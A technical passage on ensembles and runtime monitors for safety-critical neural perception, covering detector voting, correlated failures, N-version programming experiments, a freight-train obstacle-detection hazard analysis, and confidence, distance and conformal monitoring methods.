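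The usual measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose two detectors each draw a box of 100 × 100 pixels around an obstacle, one 20 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. With an offset of 40 pixels, the figure falls to 6,000 ÷ 14,000 = 0.43. If the threshold for treating two boxes as the same object is 0.5, the software now counts two objects with one vote each. A two-out-of-two rule would discard both, although both detectors had found the obstacle. For a distant obstacle only 10 pixels wide, an offset of 4 pixels is enough to cause this.

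Once the boxes are in groups, an affirmative rule keeps every group, a consensus rule keeps those found by at least half the detectors, and a unanimous rule keeps only those found by every detector. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards objects that only one detector found, on the grounds that these are generally false positives. On a train, this would also discard a real obstacle that only one detector found.

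The software must then choose a position for the box. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it. *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) describes a softer version that only lowers the scores of the overlapping boxes. *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019) averages all the matched boxes, weighting each by its confidence. If one detector places the left edge at pixel 100 with a score of 0.9 and another at pixel 120 with 0.6, the fused edge lies at pixel 108. The method also adjusts the final score by the number of detectors that contributed, as *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) explains. This can push a lone detection below the alarm threshold, so a designer who wanted one detector to be enough to raise the alarm may get something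 closer to a majority vote.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two metrics that do not depend on the voting rule. Coverage (Cov_OD), which differs from a monitor's coverage, is the share of objects and false boxes that at least one member handles correctly. Certainty (Cer_OD) is the share that all members handle correctly. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3.

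The researchers used 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. They ran one detector on up to five cameras, mounted 30 cm apart, and then up to five different detectors on the centre camera:

| Members | Cov_OD, cameras | Cer_OD, cameras | Cov_OD, detectors | Cer_OD, detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

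With five detectors, the share of errors common to all members fell from 19.4% to 4.4%. Five cameras reduced it only to 9.7%, but the comparison is biased against the five-camera setup because the correct answers were based on the centre camera's view, and objects appear slightly displaced in the side cameras' views.

Cov_OD is an upper limit, since a voting rule cannot identify which member is right. It can also rise when a useless member is added. If a detector finds two of three objects, Cov_OD is 2/3. Adding a second detector that finds nothing and draws three false boxes brings the total to six items. The only shared error is still the one missed object, so Cov_OD rises to 5/6. A designer concerned about missed obstacles should count shared misses separately.

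Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 trios from a pool of seven detectors. Trios with different architectures had the highest Cov_OD, up to 0.947, while three versions of the YOLO detector reached only 0.869. Nagao and Machida scored the trios' actual votes by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The best single detector scored 0.588, while the best trio scored 0.571 under two-of-three voting and 0.593 under the affirmative rule. As in the road-sign experiment, a majority vote that included weaker members did worse than the best member alone. However, the score combines missed objects and false boxes, so a trio with a mediocre score could still miss fewer obstacles.

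### Computation, memory and delay

An ordinary ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, M sets of weights and M runs for each input, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) sets out. Measurements for *CORE-STACK+* (2026) on a data-centre processor give an idea of the scale:

| System | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.9 ms | 4.1 GB |
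| Deep ensemble of 5 | 8.6 ms | 11.2 GB |
| Ensemble of 14 | 19.6 ms | 28.4 GB |

These runs processed 256 images at once, so the ratios are more informative for a vehicle than the times in milliseconds. Members can run in parallel on separate processors, which keeps the delay close to that of the slowest member but multiplies the hardware needed. At 120 km/h, the freight train travels only 3 m during even three 30-millisecond runs in sequence, so computing power is likely to be a tighter limit than delay.

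Running fewer members reduces the resources an ensemble uses. *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (2026) distinguishes choosing a fixed subset before deployment from choosing members anew for each input. A fixed subset uses a predictable amount of resources but cannot adapt when a different member would do better.

Members can also share layers. BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix W and gives each member i two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ, that rescale its rows and columns:

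Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, four separate members store 4,000,000 numbers, while BatchEnsemble stores 1,000,000 + 4 × 2,000 = 1,008,000. The saving cost nearly all the diversity in tests by Zamyatin and colleagues. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.8%, slightly below that of a single network, and in a separate test on MNIST the members hardly ever disagreed. The inventors of BatchEnsemble had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the method may not always do this badly. A designer can check by measuring how often the members disagree.

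*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports a more successful compromise, in which each member uses a different selection of a network's internal parts. Three such members processed a test set in 24.6 seconds, compared with 23.1 for one network and 69.1 for three separate ones. They detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the separate networks did. Any layer the members share can still pass the same error to all of them.

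Distillation saves the most computation at run time. Engineers train a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's averaged output, and install only the student. It needs no more computation than any other network of its size, and it may keep some of the ensemble's accuracy. But the student gives only one answer, so the system can no longer take a vote or treat disagreement as an alarm.

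## Estimating how often ensemble members fail together

The chance that two ensemble members miss the same obstacle depends on their individual miss probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and on the covariance of their misses, which measures how far the misses tend to coincide:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + covariance

If the members err independently, the covariance is zero and the probability that both miss is just the product. If a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely, the covariance is positive and can be much larger than the product. In that case, the individual miss probabilities are a poor guide to how often both miss.

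### Inputs of varying difficulty

Consider again a detector that errs on 0.1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, in a place where 10% of images are foggy. It errs on 2.09% of all images. A designer wants to add a second detector and has three candidates, which also err on 2.09% overall. Assume that within each kind of weather the two detectors err independently:

| Second detector | Errors in clear weather | Errors in fog | Both err, if independent overall | Both err, in fact |
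|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another camera network | 0.1% | 20% | 0.044% | 0.40% |
| Sensor unaffected by fog | 2.09% | 2.09% | 0.044% | 0.044% |
| Sensor that works better in fog | 2.31% | 0.1% | 0.044% | 0.004% |

The two camera networks err on the same image nine times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even if their development teams never spoke to each other. Most of the first network's errors occur on foggy images, and the second network gets one in five foggy images wrong.

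Eckhardt and Lee made this argument for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985). Let the difficulty θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program, out of all those that a development process might produce, fails on input x. For two programs from that process:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over the inputs met in service, and Var is the variance. A variance is never negative, so on average the two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

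Littlewood and Miller replied in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) that developers can deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, as with the sensor that works better in fog. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if one channel's difficulty is constant, as with the sensor unaffected by fog, the covariance is zero and the channels fail independently, however much the other channel's difficulty varies. They also warn that such calculations are too optimistic if difficulty varies within a class. Thick fog is harder than thin fog, so the two camera networks would probably err together on more than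 0.40% of images.

Making software versions deliberately different also has drawbacks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use different software versions on several aircraft, but the certification of those aircraft did not rely on the differences.

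### The beta factor

Engineers seldom know the difficulty of every input. A simpler model from hardware reliability uses one number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that strike all the redundant components at once. For three modules that each miss an obstacle with probability p, where any single alarm counts:

P(all three miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Suppose each module misses 1 obstacle in 1,000:

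- No shared misses: 0.001³ = 10⁻⁹, a million times better than one module.
- 5% of misses shared: 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.00095³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵, only 20 times better.

The shared misses account for nearly all of the second result. The gain is therefore limited to 1/β, and a fourth or fifth module with the same β would add almost nothing. Shared misses also make the choice of voting rule matter less. Without them, two-of-three voting improves on one module by a factor of about 330, and the any-alarm rule by a factor of a million. With 5% shared, the factors are 19 for two-of-three voting and 20 for the any-alarm rule. A designer who expects shared misses can therefore choose two-of-three voting for its fewer false alarms, with only slightly more misses.

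The model leaves out misses shared by only two of the three modules. The value of β also depends on the mix of inputs. In the fog example, the second camera network repeats 19% of the first one's errors when 10% of images are foggy, and 13% when 1% are. For two equally accurate members with rare errors, the share of repeated errors is almost the same as the correlation coefficient between their errors. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would count as negligible in most research, limits the gain from adding the second member to a factor of about 20.

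Measuring a small β takes many misses. If a module misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, a test with 10,000 obstacles yields about ten misses. Even if the other modules detect all ten, β could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that β is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 misses with none shared, which requires a test with about 59,000 obstacles. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

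### Experiments with independently written programs

The best-known test of independence used conventional programs, not perception networks. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it together. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

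Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed the same 323 and 613 others. A system that used both programs and failed only when both did would have been no better than the Virginia program alone.

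Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer remembered only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson restricted their conclusion to this one problem and did not conclude that redundant programs are useless.

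*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software from instructions. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million main tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

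That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because one poor program failed 10,469 tests, which raised the number of overlaps expected by chance. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected by chance. Many of the programs, in all three languages, had the same error, calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

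Majority votes among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. Much of this gain came from outvoting the one poor program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. About two-thirds of the trios never failed. The rest averaged 416 failures, close to the 419 joint failures among the Pascal programs, because a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

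Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, express such results as redundancy effectiveness, the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain that independence would have given:

effectiveness = (ensemble reliability − mean member reliability) ÷ (reliability under independence − mean member reliability)

The effectiveness of voting is its actual gain over single programs divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems, a vote solves 90%, and a vote among independently failing programs would solve 93%, the effectiveness is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4. On 224 programming-contest problems, effectiveness was 0.43 for trios of AI-written programs and 0.44 for groups of five, but only 0.27 for trios from a single language model. No combination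 of models beat the best single model.

Redundancy effectiveness is useful at reliabilities of around 90% but misleading for safety targets. Three modules that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and share 5% of their misses have an effectiveness of 0.95 under the any-alarm rule, meaning they achieve 95% of the possible gain in reliability. They still miss 50,000 times as many obstacles as independence predicts.

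### Error correlation between networks

Two of the experiments described in the previous section allow a similar calculation for networks. The table shows what share of a single network's errors remained after the researchers added other members, and the corresponding reduction factor:

| Ensemble | Share of errors still common to all | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar digit classifiers (Doran and Reif) | 57% | 1.8 |
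| Digit classifier and a simpler type (Doran and Reif) | 45% | 2.2 |
| One object detector on three cameras (Nagao and Machida) | 69% | 1.5 |
| One object detector on five cameras (Nagao and Machida) | 50% | 2.0 |
| Three different object detectors (Nagao and Machida) | 35% | 2.9 |
| Five different object detectors (Nagao and Machida) | 23% | 4.4 |

If the five detectors had been equally accurate and independent, the last factor would have been about 700. The digit figures count only cases where both classifiers gave the same wrong digit, so the true overlap may be larger. The figures for different detectors may also be too favorable, since their metric can improve when a detector adds false boxes. None of the six figures comes from a safety-critical system in service, but all are far above the 5% in the worked example.

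Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that separately collected data changed errors most and new starting weights least, and their ranking remains the best guide to where diversity comes from. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) adds measurements for models trained on the same data. On small photographs, two convolutional networks (the usual type for images) made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other types of model. Correlations were more widespread among large language models fine-tuned to classify financial news, which the researchers attribute to the models' similar architecture. In a house-price test, eight models that each lacked a different input still had moderately to strongly correlated errors. Changing one input is therefore a poor way to get diversity if the models keep the other informative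 inputs.

Researchers know less about whether errors overlap more among more accurate networks. They might, because better training could remove the easy errors first and leave mainly errors on images that are hard for every network, such as a person half hidden behind a signal box. For generated code, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger language models overlapped less with those of other models, possibly because the weaker ones tended to make the same simple mistakes. But failures overlapped more on tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

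Neither result necessarily holds for cameras. Li and colleagues trained their image classifiers on only 2,000 pictures and did not optimise their accuracy, so their correlations don't show whether the results carry over. The rate at which networks give the same answer doesn't show how often they fail together, because two classifiers that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of images, even if they never miss the same one. A designer who replaces a member with a more accurate one therefore has to measure the shared misses again.

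Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov advise designers not to assume that ensemble members fail independently, and to use measured failure correlations where possible (*Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance on autonomous vehicles published by the University of York). They also suggest dividing the operating conditions by type of difficulty. For an obstacle detector, this would mean counting shared misses separately for fog, darkness and partly hidden objects, since the overall rate can be low even if every member fails in one of these conditions.

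### The freight-train study

Gleirscher and colleagues use six channels, two per module, to detect obstacles. The two channels in a module have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. One uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing without machine learning. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and it signals a fault if they disagree for long.

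Three such modules, with different training and software, feed a second voter that lets the train continue only if all three report a clear track. The study calls the two arrangements 2oo2 and 3oo3, counting the votes needed to continue. They are 1oo2 and 1oo3 if we count the votes needed to stop, as we did for the pressure transmitters.

An ordinary obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it. Fog, snow or a sandstorm could blind every camera at once, but the researchers expect the sensors to recognise such images, for example because consecutive images show no shapes. They assume at least one of a module's two channels will then raise a fault and stop the train. They also assume the voters and other conventional software contain no dangerous design errors, because developers would build them to SIL 4.

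The study proposes a statistical test to check whether a module's two channels err independently. Both channels process the same series of obstacle images, and for each image an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard test for association between two variables, then checks whether the two sets of marked pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, the researchers conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently and multiply the miss probabilities.

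This conclusion does not follow. One channel may rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, and both may still miss a dark object at dusk. Conversely, two good channels should often rely on the same pixels, those that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a pair whose misses are independent. A chi-squared test that finds no association is also weak evidence of independence, especially when misses are rare. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would directly measure how often they fail together.

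For the hazard rate, Gleirscher and colleagues represent each module as a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves between states at specified rates. They find that sensor and voter faults play no significant role, so simple multiplication reproduces the result. With a 4% miss probability per channel and two demanding events a day, a separate sampling method being available to check the channel figure:

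- One module misses: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- Hazard rate with one module: (2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour
- Hazard rate with three modules: (2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The study reports a one-module rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, less than half of what its inputs give. Assuming one event a day instead of two would give 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, which may explain the error. The study also gives a module's miss probability as 0.0016 to 0.005 when each channel misses 2% to 10%, but multiplying the two channels' probabilities gives 0.0004 to 0.01. Neither discrepancy affects the final figure, which follows from the inputs. Even with a 10% miss probability per channel, the three-module rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, just below the target of 10⁻⁷.

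On these figures, the train would miss an obstacle about once in 330,000 years of continuous operation, and the researchers describe the detection function as certifiable today. This low rate depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. The next table adds shared misses. In the middle column, all three modules share some of their misses, but the two channels within each module err independently. In the last column, all six channels share some of their misses.

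| Share of misses in common | Hazard rate per hour, shared by three modules | Hazard rate per hour, shared by six channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

To meet the target, the modules can share at most about 1 in 1,300 of their misses, or the channels 1 in 33,000 of theirs. Five different detectors in a driving simulator shared nearly a quarter of their errors. Conventional image processing may differ more from a network than one network does from another, but nobody has shown a difference large enough to meet the train's target. Confirming the limit of 1 in 33,000 by testing would take about 100,000 misses by one channel, none of them shared by all six channels, or 2.5 million independent encounters with obstacles.

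The study also leaves out false alarms because its model covers only situations with an obstacle or degraded images. Any of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised a false alarm in 2% of clear scenes, independently of the others, the system would raise one in 11% of them.

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners to reduce the hazard rate further. These sensors would help more than extra cameras, since they have difficulty with different things than cameras do. But if all six camera channels shared 5% of their misses, a radar that missed 1 obstacle in 100 independently of the cameras would lower the hazard rate only to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, still 17 times the target.

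## Self-monitoring of inputs, internal state and confidence

A vote cannot correct an error that every member of an ensemble makes. A self-monitor instead estimates whether a network's answer is likely to be wrong, so that the system can brake, slow down or hand over control.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they examine. They built one of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing, and ran them in series:

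1. Before the network runs, the first monitor checks that the aircraft is inside the approach cone for which engineers designed the system, for example within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolling by no more than 10°.
2. The second checks whether the image resembles the training images.
3. After the network has run, the third checks its internal values for signs of an error.

The first monitor relies on position and motion sensors, so only the other two are strictly self-monitors. When the researchers added fog, blur or noise to their test images, the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the first monitor could not detect the change. Training data can also fall outside the design domain. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) in the public training set lay inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest.

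### Confidence thresholds and calibration

The simplest self-monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low. A classifier usually computes confidence from its final scores z with the softmax function:

confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Scores of 4 for "obstacle" and 1 for "clear" give a confidence of 95% in "obstacle". With an alarm threshold of 90%, the system accepts this answer.

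A neural network can give a very confident answer for an input far from its training data, simply because the input values are large. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles every score. Scores of 4 and 1 become 8 and 2, and the confidence rises from 95.3% to 99.8%, although the image contains no new evidence of an obstacle.

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort test answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If 800 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 200 fall in a bin with 60% for both, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 =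 0.04.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all scores by a constant chosen on held-out examples. A constant of 2 turns scores of 4 and 1 into 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. With two classes, this keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so a monitor with a suitably adjusted threshold catches exactly the same errors as before. Calibration brings confidence closer to actual accuracy, but it doesn't make the monitor better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A network that is right 99% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 99% is perfectly calibrated, but a monitor can't use that confidence to detect which answers are wrong.

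A further problem with object detectors is that they assign confidence only to the boxes they draw, so a missed obstacle has no confidence score. Lowering the threshold recovers some faint detections, but not obstacles that produced no response at all. Finding no runway during a landing is suspicious, but on a railway "no obstacle" is the normal output, so it doesn't indicate a miss.

### Distance from the training data

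A second type of monitor measures how far an input lies from the training data. Dario and colleagues use four properties of the whole image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fit a statistical distribution to each property over the training images. An image sets off an alarm if any of its properties falls in the extremes of that distribution, such as the outer 1%.

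The method needs little computation and is easy to inspect, but combining several checks produces many false alarms. If each range excludes 1% of ordinary images and the properties vary independently, the four checks together flag 3.9% of ordinary images. At 10 images per second, this causes about one false alarm every 2.5 seconds.

Whole-image statistics are also poor at noticing an unfamiliar object in a clear picture. Other monitors therefore measure distance between the network's internal values, or features, which carry more information about content. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

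D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where z is the list of features for the new image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ describes how the features vary together. For two unrelated features, this amounts to counting standard deviations. If one feature is 3 units from its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is 10 units away with a standard deviation of 10, the distance is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. Since the features come from the network itself, two images that the network cannot tell apart will get the same distance.

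### Activation patterns

Activation monitors compare the network's internal values with those recorded in training. The simplest records the lowest and highest value of each unit, which together form a box, and raises an alarm when any unit leaves its range. Suppose the training examples for the toy braking network from the start produce h₁ between 0 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. A very fast approach at very short range, with s = 0.9 and d = 0.1, gives h₁ = 1.7 and sets off an alarm. A slower approach, with s = 0.3 and d = 0.5, gives h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = 0.2, which are both within range, so there is no alarm.

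A single box can enclose a lot of space that no training example occupied. Dario and colleagues therefore divide the recorded values into groups, each with its own box, and they record only values from correct detections. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this second refinement in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving out such images slightly raised the average share of errors the monitor caught, from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

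Guérin and colleagues describe another variant, which stores the patterns of active units seen in training and rejects any new pattern. Forty on-off units have about a trillion possible patterns, far more than any training set contains. A practical monitor therefore has to tolerate some new patterns, which again requires choosing a threshold.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble can also act as a monitor if the system treats disagreement among its members as an alarm. Five networks that give "obstacle" scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average as five that all give 0.5, but the standard deviation of their scores is 0.36 instead of zero.

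The two cases can have different causes. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which a better network or better training could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data, as when two people label the same image differently. Disagreement between ensemble members mainly indicates epistemic uncertainty. If all five members have learned that an image is ambiguous, they may agree on a score of 0.5, so the monitor also needs to check their average score.

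Neither check detects a confident error that all the members share. In the driving-simulator test from the previous section, five different detectors shared 23% of one detector's errors. A disagreement alarm would have missed all of these, so its risk-reduction factor would be at most 4.4 even if it caught every other error.

Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from one network by switching off random units on each run. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, combined the two methods in a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates. They ran the image network 32 times with dropout and passed each result to five control networks, for 160 predictions per image. On mildly irregular tracks, the drone passed an average of 19.8 gates, compared with 17.7 for a version without dropout in the image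 network. On more irregular tracks, it passed 9.2 instead of 6.0. However, its uncertainty estimates were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.0070, about five times that of the version without dropout. Good performance therefore does not show that a system's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

### Conformal prediction with a reject option

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and makes the sets just large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. For a classifier and a probability of 99%, the procedure is:

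1. Run the network on n labelled images that played no part in its training. For each, record 1 minus the confidence in the correct class.
2. Sort these n values from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the value at position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new image, put every class with a confidence of at least 1 − q into the set.
4. If the set contains exactly one class, accept it. Otherwise reject the image and activate the fallback.

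With 999 images, q is the 990th value. If that value is 0.92, every class with at least 8% confidence enters the set. An image with 95% confidence for "obstacle" and 5% for "clear" gets only the "obstacle" label, while one with 85% and 15% gets both labels and goes to the fallback.

The set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 99%, however badly calibrated the network is, though a poor network produces larger sets and more rejections. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new image and the calibration images were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The assumption fails if the season is foggier than when the calibration images were taken, or if the images come from a video in which each frame resembles the one before.

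Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all images, including the rejected ones. Suppose a two-class system processes 10,000 images and rejects 5,000 because both classes are in the set. Those sets always contain the correct class, so all 100 errors that the guarantee allows can fall among the 5,000 accepted answers, giving them an error rate of 2%, compared with 1% over all images.

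Rare events are a worse problem. If 1 image in 1,000 shows an obstacle, a system that misses every obstacle is still right 99.9% of the time and satisfies the guarantee. Calibrating on obstacle images alone fixes this by giving a guarantee for obstacles as a group. But n images cannot support a useful guarantee for a miss probability below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 independent obstacle images. Even then, dark or half-hidden obstacles can have a much higher miss probability than the group.

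### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

All these monitors trade missed errors against false alarms. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of that trade. In the simplest version, every error counts equally:

- Safety gain: the number of errors that set off an alarm, divided by the number of inputs.
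- Residual hazard: the number of errors that set off no alarm, divided by the number of inputs.
- Availability cost: the number of correct answers that set off an alarm, divided by the number of inputs.

Take a network that makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, with a monitor that raises an alarm whenever confidence is below a threshold. The counts here are invented:

| | Alarm below 70% confidence | Alarm below 95% confidence |
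|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | 990 |
| Safety gain | 0.0060 | 0.0090 |
| Residual hazard | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| Availability cost | 0.0099 | 0.0990 |
| Risk-reduction factor | 2.5 | 10 |

The risk-reduction factors assume that the fallback always works. Raising the threshold cuts the residual hazard by a factor of four but causes ten times as many false alarms, and only 1 alarm in 12 is then justified. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's own error rate, here 0.01, which is a useful check on published results. For comparison, a device that raised an alarm on a random 10% of inputs would catch about 10 of the 100 errors.

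The full version of the measures gives each outcome one score for safety and another for progress with the task, so that a harmless error can count for less than a dangerous one. This can change the result completely. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose camera had faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels while a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. The researchers scored the same 53 runs in two ways:

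| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors on single images, with few false alarms. It prevented about four of eight accidents, but the car lost 80% of its driving time. Each run ended at the first false alarm, so even a low false-alarm rate per image stopped the car early. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, but the 80% loss shows that a per-image rate is a poor guide to how usable a vehicle will be.

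### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many researchers evaluate monitors by how well they recognise out-of-distribution inputs, but a network can get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) and the survey by Ferreira and colleagues instead evaluate a monitor by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers and accepts its right ones.

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated a detector that flagged every unfamiliar image and no others. They then mixed ordinary test images with images of new classes, images with changed brightness or blur, and adversarial images, which contain tiny deliberate changes meant to cause errors. They ran 54 tests, using 27 mixtures on each of two types of network. With new classes, the detector caught a median of less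 than 93% of errors, and with the other changes it caught even fewer. Most monitors in use are far from perfect even at recognising unfamiliar images.

Even a detector that identifies every unfamiliar input perfectly will reject some that the network would have classified correctly. One network was still right on 80.4% of photographs at twice the normal brightness, so rejecting all of them would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one. At three times the normal brightness, its accuracy was 55.2%. There is also no clear point at which a brightened photograph becomes unfamiliar.

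The figure of 93% is probably too favourable for service, because such tests contain many more unfamiliar images than a vehicle would meet. A simple calculation shows the effect. Assume a network errs on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class, and add a perfect detector of new classes:

- Half the images are unfamiliar: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95% of errors caught.
- 1% of the images are unfamiliar: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17% of errors caught.

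The same flawless detector reduces risk by a factor of 21 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. A designer who knows only that a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs therefore knows almost nothing about what share of errors it catches.

### Monitors tested on driving images

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that uses human-readable rules to predict perception errors from driving conditions. Its inputs are the weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. A learning program groups similar conditions into "data clouds", each with a typical example, and gives each cloud a fuzzy rule (one that applies by degrees) for whether the object detector will miss something. Training on 6,127 street images produced ten clouds, two of which predicted unreliable detection. One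 of these two covered dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights.

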